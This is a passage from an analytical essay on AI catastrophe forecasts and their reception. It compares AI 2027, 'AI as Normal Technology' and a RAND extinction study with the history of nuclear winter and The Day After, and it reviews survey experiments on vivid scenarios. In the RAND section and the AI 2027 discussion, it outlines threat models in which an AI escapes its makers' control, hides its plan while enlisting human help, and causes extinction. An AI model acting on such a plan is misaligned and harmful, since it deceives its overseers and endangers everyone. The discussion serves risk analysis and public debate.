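Marcus has his own stake in the debate. He has spent years arguing that large language models are the wrong approach, and his essay ends by asking readers to subscribe to his newsletter. He gave AI agents only a small chance of reliably advancing AI research by the end of 2025. About ten months after that deadline, METR found that AI was substantially speeding up Anthropic's research. That delay was much shorter than the years or decades he expected for the scenario as a whole.

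### AI as a normal technology

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, two Princeton computer scientists published the best-known alternative to it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued that people should treat AI as a tool they can control, rather than as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI will be unimportant.

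"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will change society slowly because its effects depend on people using it, and organisations are slow to adopt tools where mistakes could cause serious harm. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop because developers cannot safely let them learn by crashing.

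*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, answered that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. More importantly, the scenario requires rapid adoption only by the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. If AI improves itself inside a company's data centres, slow adoption by hospitals hardly matters. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether research can accelerate as much as the scenario requires before the rest of the economy catches up. Evidence about adoption, such as slow productivity growth, does not settle this.

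Narayanan and Kapoor also called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could show this. Their example was the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements ruled it out. They argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

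The AI Futures Project replied that probabilities of nuclear war are hardly better. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. The team also recalled early March 2020, when some commentators thought a pandemic too speculative to worry about because the new coronavirus had not yet spread widely outside China. It admitted that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, had come to nothing. One well-chosen example proves little about AI, but the team is right that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if the danger did not exist, as Weinberger did in his 1985 report on nuclear winter.

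Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for AI risks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they agreed that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They argued against restricting which models companies may release, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They preferred to strengthen hospitals and power grids against hacking and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help regardless of who the attacker was, and some might also hinder an AI acting on its own. But they would do little to stop an AI's makers from losing control of it, which is the step that worries Kokotajlo most.

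Narayanan and Kapoor also made some testable claims, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, describes their predictions in these areas as already false or about to be. But Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date for when AI might stop being normal, which makes their overall view harder to refute than a scenario with a year in its title. They also have a stake in the thesis, which Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, present as a book project.

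### RAND looks for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer led a RAND team that studied whether an AI could kill everyone, without asking whether it would try. He described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the sceptical hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out.

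| Method | RAND's judgment | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not enough | Survivors, even after a nuclear winter |
| Engineered diseases | Plausible | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Carbon dioxide | Not enough | People could move towards the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Sufficient | Making hundreds of millions of tonnes undetected |

The team thought that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads at the most flammable places, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs. This agrees with what Turco told the *New York Times* in 1990, but not with Sagan's view that extinction was a "real possibility". A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. But the team concluded that several diseases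 together could probably kill nearly everyone they reached.

Vermeer wrote that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help while hiding its plan, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. He thought it plausible that someone would build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

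Both sides can cite the RAND study. Vermeer called extinction "very hard", which counts against scenarios that make it look easy. But his team started with a sceptical hypothesis and could not uphold it, which makes the result more convincing than the same finding from campaigners. *AI 2027* uses biological weapons, a route RAND found plausible, and meets the study's fourth requirement with robots from converted car factories, a step Marcus thought far too easy. The RAND study gives no probabilities. It also considered only dangers people already understand, so it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence might invent.

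Vermeer rejected shutting down AI development because people care a lot about its benefits. That explains why a shutdown would be unpopular, but his research did not compare those benefits with the risk.

### What people take from nuclear winter

Some writers have applied the history of nuclear winter directly to AI. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack objected to a May 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI experts and executives placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. They thought that comparing AI to a nuclear attack encouraged the all-or-nothing thinking that had made the arms race more dangerous. In the version carried by Stanford, they instead compare AI to the uncertain, cascading disruption of a nuclear winter, and give disinformation and political polarisation as early examples.

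Nuclear winter does work through a chain of uncertain effects on food and trade, but the theory did not prevent all-or-nothing thinking. Sagan's threshold divided possible arsenals into safe and catastrophic ones. Nuclear winter is also a poor comparison for disinformation, because it would follow a single war that leaders could decide not to fight, whereas disinformation builds up from millions of small acts.

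Others besides Harris and Raskin want a *Day After* for AI. Internet forum users have proposed a blockbuster that starts in the present, moves to likely near-term events, and ends in disaster, so that viewers recognise each stage when it arrives. One user credits the 1983 film with depressing Reagan so much that it contributed to his turn towards arms control, but Reagan had offered the core of the 1987 treaty two years before he saw the film. Nuclear winter researchers similarly wrote in Physics Today (2026) that their findings helped motivate Gorbachev and Reagan. Gorbachev's 2000 interview supports the claim about him, but there is much less evidence that the findings motivated Reagan.

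The proposed film could also become outdated, a risk that its supporters overlook and that *The Day After* did not face. The 1983 film gave no date for its war, whereas a film that shows the next few years of AI could look silly by the time it reaches television.

Other forum writers doubt that anyone should imitate Sagan. One suspected that he had reasoned badly, noted that some people accused the 1983 study of deliberate alarmism, and thought that the Kuwaiti fires had contradicted its predictions. But the exaggeration was in Sagan's publicity, not the study, and the forecast for Kuwait came eight years later. Another writer replied that Sagan had at least acted effectively in a complicated situation. This writer admired him more than Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly treated a missile warning as a false alarm in 1983, because Petrov, in the writer's view, had simply been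 in the right place.

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, drew a more careful lesson in the 2021 podcast episode *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*. He said that because Sagan campaigned against nuclear weapons, people in the military might suspect that Sagan and others like him had biased the choices in their models. Shulman had therefore supported funding for further research, and especially valued work that could show nuclear winter to be wrong. The distrust he described was real, though it probably did not decide policy. Ross, meanwhile, is just as suspicious of the weapons laboratories. Shulman's remedy works for both suspicions, and the AI Futures Project did something similar when it paid critics for finding errors.

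In 2023 a member of the AI safety community warned colleagues that they might have won public attention too early. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the argument went, the alarm of 2023 would look foolish by 2028, like the forecasts of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about the exhaustion of resources. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed, and people would stop heeding the warnings just as the real danger began. Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so nobody would think the concern silly. The evidence so far supports that reply, because public alarm was much greater in September 2026 than in 2023.

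The warning does have a precedent in Sagan's forecast for Kuwait. The forecast proved wrong within months, and Crichton was still using it to argue against the whole nuclear winter theory twelve years later.

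## Surveys and experiments on the effect of vivid scenarios

In the weeks before ABC showed *The Day After* in November 1983, people on both sides of the argument over nuclear weapons expected it to have a powerful effect. Two associations of psychiatrists and one of paediatricians warned of psychological harm. According to Daniel, Wolff and Smith's *War of the Worlds Revisited* (1987), the Federal Emergency Management Agency increased its staffing to prepare for distressed viewers. But researchers who questioned parents the night after the broadcast found that the film had not upset children very much overall.

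Other researchers surveyed adults before and after the broadcast. Their results are directly relevant to Harris and Raskin's hopes for a similar film about AI.

### The audience of *The Day After*

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people in their households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people had nuclear war on their minds more, gave themselves a smaller chance of surviving one, and fewer of them wanted to survive it. They had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a war, but were more likely to say they intended to campaign against one. This intention rose most among people who had watched the film.

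Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, found much less. They telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. Opinions on armaments and nuclear war did not shift noticeably. The researchers also found no sign of a new movement in the messages sent to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The one clear change helped Reagan, which they attributed to the kind of rally behind a president that often follows a national crisis.

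These results conflict less than they seem to, because Crossen and colleagues asked mainly about policy, while Schofield and Pavelchak asked mainly about feelings, expectations and intentions. A viewer could be badly frightened and still conclude that the country needed its missiles, as Reagan did in his diary. Opinion on the freeze itself also had little room to move, because many Americans already supported one and a film about burns and fallout in Kansas gave them no reason to trust the Soviet Union more. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, reports that by 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze and just as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour it.

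It is harder to say whether the film made people act. Schofield and Pavelchak measured intentions, and people can easily tell an interviewer that they mean to join a campaign without ever joining one. Overpeck thinks the film had little effect on opinion about the freeze but drew many Americans into the debate. Both could be true. If one viewer in a thousand had become an activist, an audience of 100 million would have produced 100,000 activists, but a survey of 1,000 viewers would have included about one.

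### Who watched, and what else they had heard

People chose whether to watch the film, so viewers and non-viewers probably differed beforehand. Those already worried about nuclear war may have been more likely to watch it, or less likely. Questioning the same people twice removes differences that stay constant, such as a lifelong interest in politics, but it does not account for people who became more anxious during November and watched the film for that reason.

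The publicity causes a second problem, because people who missed the film had still heard a great deal about it. Schofield and Pavelchak found that many of the changes occurred across their whole sample, and concluded that the controversy had contributed to them. If worry rose by 10 percentage points among viewers and by 8 among everyone else, comparing the two groups would show an effect of only 2 points, although the film's publicity may have caused some or all of the other 8.

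Other news may also have changed people's answers. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks on missiles in Europe, so anyone interviewed after that had a new reason to worry. The earlier answers were not an unaffected baseline either, because two weeks before the broadcast, Sagan's *Parade* article had been out for a week and the argument about the film had already begun.

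In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) expected the film to weaken viewers' intention to stop nuclear war, because it frightened them without showing them how to remove the danger. He tested 63 undergraduates before and after the film and gave questionnaires to 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, but non-viewers became more favourable to nuclear warfare. He suggested this might be because all the discussion made non-viewers think about the subject without the film's images. The evidence is weak because his groups were students at a time of heavy news coverage and, as he acknowledged, most other studies of the film did not show the same pattern.

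His worry about fear without a remedy was reasonable, though. Diamond and Bachman's 1986 analysis of surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984 separated two attitudes that people usually lump together as nuclear anxiety. Students high in "concern" often worried about nuclear war and tended to be interested in government and willing to take part in politics. Students high in "despair" thought annihilation likely and tended to take little interest in politics. The two attitudes were uncorrelated. Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents showed some of each after watching *The Day After*, since they felt less able to prevent a war but more inclined to try.

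### How long the effect lasted

Crossen and colleagues measured opinion within hours. The best evidence on longer-term effects comes from polls that repeated the same question. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, traced one such question, which pollsters asked for *Time* magazine seven times between June 1983 and November 1985. In June 1983, 51 per cent of Americans said that the possibility of nuclear war worried them "a lot". By late September the figure had risen to 59 per cent, probably because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. In early December, after the *Parade* article and the broadcast of *The Day After*, it was 60 per cent.

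A one-point change is well within sampling error. Powell suggests that the public was already saturated, since 86 per cent worried at least a little in September. But 41 per cent were not yet worried a lot, so worry could still have increased substantially. More likely, the film's effect on worry was small, or most of it had faded in the 18 days between the broadcast and the December poll.

Americans did not start to think nuclear war was more likely, either. In the polls Powell collected for 1982, an average of about 40 per cent expected a nuclear war. The average was about 39 per cent in 1983 and mostly fell after that. The questions varied in wording and covered different periods, so small differences between years mean little, but the polls show no jump.

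Belief about what a war would be like may have changed more. In March 1982, 53 per cent of Americans told the *Los Angeles Times* poll that they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war. By November 1985 it was 63 per cent. The polls sampled 1,503 and 2,041 people, so a rise of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. It fits Schofield and Pavelchak's finding that people had less desire to survive. *The Day After* and nuclear winter are both plausible causes, but three and a half years passed between the two polls, and the film was only one of many films, books and songs on the subject.

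The surveys therefore offer some support for Harris and Raskin's claims about fear and intentions, but very little for their claims about policy. The film may still have affected the president, but surveys of the public cannot test that.

### A one-minute briefing on nuclear winter

Forty years later Paul Ingram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, tested the effect of the nuclear winter scenario directly. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram 2023) describes an online experiment with 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States in January 2023, eleven months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

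Half of the participants in each country first answered questions about nuclear winter and then saw two graphics for a minute. The graphics explained the theory and gave death tolls for wars of three sizes, taken from the 2022 study by Xia and others. Ingram told these participants that scientists still disagreed about the scale. The other half saw none of this. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia exploded three Hiroshima-sized weapons over mostly rural parts of Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people, and said how strongly they would support various responses.

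Few people claimed to know much about nuclear winter. In Britain, 5.4 per cent said they knew a lot about it from the 1980s, 3.2 per cent from recent media and 1.6 per cent from recent academic work. The American figures were 9.1, 7.5 and 5.2 per cent. In its press release, the University of Cambridge (2023) described these respondents as the people who had heard of the subject, which understates public awareness. Participants answered on a sliding scale from "never heard of it" to "know a lot", and the percentages cover only those near the top.

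The briefing reduced support for a nuclear strike on Russia by about three percentage points in each country. The last two rows of the table are calculated from Ingram's figures for the other groups.

| Support for a nuclear strike on Russia | Without the briefing | With the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| All British participants | 21% | 18% |
| All American participants | 21% | 18% |
| British Conservative voters | 33% | 22% |
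| American Democratic voters | 25% | 16% |
| Other British participants | 19% | 17% |
| Other American participants | 17% | 20% |

Ingram reported that support fell by 13 per cent in Britain and 16 per cent in the United States. These figures are correct but easy to misread, because they are percentages of the original support. A fall from 21 to 18 per cent is a loss of a seventh of the original support, or about three people in a hundred giving a different answer.

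He also described his results as statistically significant at the 95 per cent level, but a standard test does not confirm this for either country alone. If the briefing had no effect, a difference as large as the American one would still occur about 8 times in 100, and one as large as the British about 15 times. The evidence is stronger when the countries are combined. Of 1,500 people in each group, 315 supported retaliation without the briefing and 266 with it, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about twice in 100 times. The true effect could plausibly be anything from half a percentage point to six points.

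The American result depends entirely on Democrats. Among everyone else, support for a nuclear strike was slightly higher with the briefing than without it. Perhaps Democrats were more willing to believe climate scientists, or wanted to protect a Democratic president from a disastrous decision. But dividing a sample by party, age and sex usually produces some group with a striking result, and Ingram does not say whether he chose to look at supporters of the two governments before or after he saw the data.

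The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of nuclear winter. The graphics gave deaths from the explosions as well as from famine, so some participants may have reacted to the explosions. Only the briefed group had just answered a question about how many people a large nuclear war would kill through blast, radiation and starvation. Thinking about that for half a minute might put someone off nuclear retaliation without any graphics. Ingram asked participants afterwards how much the risk of global famine had influenced them, but he did not publish the answers, which could have helped to show how much the famine risk mattered. ScienceAlert noted that the report had not been peer reviewed.

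Participants also heard no opposing arguments. They read the graphics and answered a few minutes later, whereas in a real crisis officials and commentators would go on television to say that the famine estimates were exaggerated. Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, studied what happens when people hear both sides. (This Sagan is the political scientist Scott Sagan, not the astronomer.) They tested messages about whether using nuclear weapons would be legal, whether it would work militarily and whether it would encourage others to use them. Most had modest effects that opposing arguments could reverse. The most effective message was a warning that American use would set a precedent, making America's adversaries more likely to use nuclear weapons later.

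Vivid detail seems to matter in experiments of this kind. The War Prevention Initiative summarises American surveys from 2018 in which vivid information about the effects of an attack on a city made people less willing to support it, as did an explicit risk of retaliation. Respondents were deciding whether to approve an attack, so the information described the direct result of their choice. A reader of an AI scenario usually has no such decision to make.

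### Why detail makes a forecast more believable

Participants in these experiments mostly judged how bad an event would be. Readers of a scenario forecast also have to judge how likely the event is, and detail can distort that judgment.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose experiment about the bank teller Linda came up in Marcus's criticism of *AI 2027*, published their main results on the subject in 1983. In one test, they asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in July 1982 to estimate probabilities. Half estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. As with Linda, the more detailed event cannot be more likely than the simpler one it includes, but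 the typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

Adding an invasion of Poland made a suspension of relations seem more likely because it supplied a cause. A suspension for no stated reason is hard to picture, but it seems a natural response to an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman got a similar result when they asked students about floods. The students thought a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America was less likely than an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

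Each forecaster in the conference experiment saw only one version, so none could notice the contradiction. Readers of a scenario are in the same position. Someone who reads that OpenBrain's AI escapes control after a particular series of events in 2027 does not usually estimate the chance of losing control by any route, then check that it is higher than their estimate for that particular series.

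Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely without adding any information. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that each group then tended to rate its imagined result as more likely than the other group did. His explanation was that people judge probability partly by how easily an event comes to mind, and an event they have just pictured comes to mind easily.

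Imagining an outcome can make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. In 1985, Steven Sherman and his colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. This made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and tiredness, but less likely when they were vague and strange. Nuclear war resembles wars people have seen on film, while the final chapters of *AI 2027* describe events unlike anything people have experienced. Reading *AI 2027* may therefore make its early steps more believable and its ending less so.

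The inconsistency in these experiments shows that at least one of the two estimates is wrong, but not which one. The forecasters who were asked only about the suspension, and put it at 0.14 per cent, may not have thought of a Polish invasion. If so, their estimate was too low, and the more detailed version reminded the other group of a real danger. Defenders of scenarios can fairly say that people neglect dangers they have never pictured, though critics can reply that people don't learn how common a danger is by picturing it.

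### Six likely steps

Arithmetic gives a partial defence against a good story. Suppose that a scenario needs six steps, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 26 per cent

The reader finds every step convincing, but if each step has an 80 per cent chance of being right given the steps before it, a four-step story has only about a 41 per cent chance of being right (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

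Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps is only valid if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and people often forget this. Someone might put the chance that an AI will run most of a company's research by 2030 at 30 per cent. If asked to assume that AI already writes all the company's code and chooses many of its experiments, the same person might say 85 per cent. Marcus's calculation multiplied estimates of the first kind, which counts the same doubt several times and makes the result far too small.

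Even if the 26 per cent figure is correct, it applies only to that sequence of events. The war in *The Day After* begins with a crisis over Berlin. In 1983 the chance of that particular war was small, but a war could also have begun in the Middle East or with a false alarm. If a catastrophe could happen in twenty mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1 per cent chance, its total probability would be 20 per cent, even though each way was very unlikely. Showing that one scenario is improbable therefore does not show that the catastrophe it illustrates is improbable.

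This reply has its own weakness, because listing routes also inflates estimates. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler showed in the 1990s that people's estimates for separate natural causes of death, such as heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, add up to more than similar people's estimates for natural death as a whole. A campaigner who asks people to estimate twenty separate ways AI could kill everyone will probably get a higher total than one who asks only about the overall risk. It is safer to estimate the overall risk first, then the separate routes, and to ask why the two answers disagree.

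### Tests of messages about AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as discrimination and disinformation, as critics of extinction warnings often say. Across three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 participants to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms. Present harms worried participants much more than catastrophe did.

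That is good evidence against the simplest form of the criticism, since the samples were large and participants were randomly assigned what to read. But a scenario that takes an hour to read may affect readers differently from a headline. Concern about extinction could also still crowd out other subjects in politics, because it is harder for a parliament to debate two bills at once than for a person to worry about two things at once.

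In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked what campaigners should talk about. They wrote 18 short messages on six themes and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages, and the researchers combined the choices into a ranking. Jobs and children ranked highest. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

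Participants had to choose between messages, so the results give a clear ranking but don't show how strong each message is. If all 18 messages had moved people to write to their representatives, one theme would still have come last. The researchers had no comparison group that saw no messages, and they did not check whether anyone later signed a petition. Each theme's rank also depends on only three short messages. One message about an AI therapist did so badly that it lowered the score of the mental health theme, whose other two messages scored about average. Better writing might have moved existential risk up the list, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style.

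Their own focus groups weaken the case for talking about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but they rarely connected this with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message can therefore do better than every alternative tested without leading people to demand a law.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor performance of extinction scenarios to three habits of mind: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers with no link to their lives. They think underestimating exponential growth reduces the effect of *AI 2027*, because readers find such rapid change unrealistic. *The Day After* does not fit this explanation well, since they count it as a success although it was about mass death. They answer that in 1983 many millions of people remembered bombed cities, so nuclear war was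 not remote from experience. This is plausible for Europe and Japan, but the American audience in the surveys had mostly seen such cities only in photographs. The paper also cites Schofield and Pavelchak as evidence that the film mobilised the public, but their study found stronger intentions to act together with a weaker belief that action would help.

The paper's claim that extinction warnings had failed to engage the public was fair in November 2025, when searches for "AI extinction" had been very low for years. The claim has looked weaker since Coxon resigned in September 2026 and his post drew attention, but that attention is still not the organised demand for policy that the paper examined.

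Noah Wilson's pilot study came closest to testing the effect of a story. He gave each of 100 Americans, including 20 friends and relatives, one of four short texts: a summary of experts' views, an explanation of how AIs pursue goals, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story in which people gradually lose control. After reading for about three minutes, 79 per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80 per cent said they were more supportive of regulation. Average scores on both questions were highest among those who read the story and lowest among those who read the explanation of goals.

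Wilson's design cannot support his conclusion that people's views are easy to influence. He asked readers how much the text had changed their views instead of measuring those views before and after, and no group read an unrelated text for comparison. People who have just read a warning from a researcher, especially one who is a friend, also know which answer he hopes for. The differences between the four texts were small enough to be chance. With 25 readers for each text, the study could have detected only a large advantage for the story, so it leaves open whether the story had more effect than the other texts.

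### Concern, policy and accuracy

Beliefs about a danger, worry about it and support for action can change independently. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 67 per cent of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, and 22 per cent thought it moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. Yet 72 per cent worried about it little or not at all. Wilson takes this as a failure to see the implications, but it could equally be a sensible response to a danger people think they can do nothing about. In a 1981 *Newsweek* poll that Powell cites, 47 per cent of Americans said they were concerned about nuclear war but tried to put it out of their minds.

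None of these experiments measured whether vivid material made people's beliefs more accurate. Ingram asked participants before the briefing how many people a nuclear war would kill, but did not ask again afterwards. Wilson did not test what his readers had understood. A frightening text that raises concern by a fifth is effective campaign material, but whether it informs readers depends on what they believed beforehand. According to Todd, the public was among the groups that most underestimated AI progress, so a reader who finished *AI 2027* in 2025 expecting AI to improve rapidly at programming may well have ended up closer to the truth, even if the scenario's dates were somewhat early. The same reader may also have become much more confident of an AI takeover, which no event since then has confirmed or ruled out.

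Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They would give one group all of *AI 2027*, a second group a dry summary with the same claims and probabilities, and a third group something unrelated. After one month and again after six, they would ask all three groups how concerned they were, which policies they supported and what they forecast for things that can be checked, such as AI companies' revenue and the length of task an AI can complete. Any difference between the first two groups would show the effect of the storytelling. Researchers could score the forecasts within a year or two, which they could not do for viewers of *The Day After* because the war in the film did not happen.
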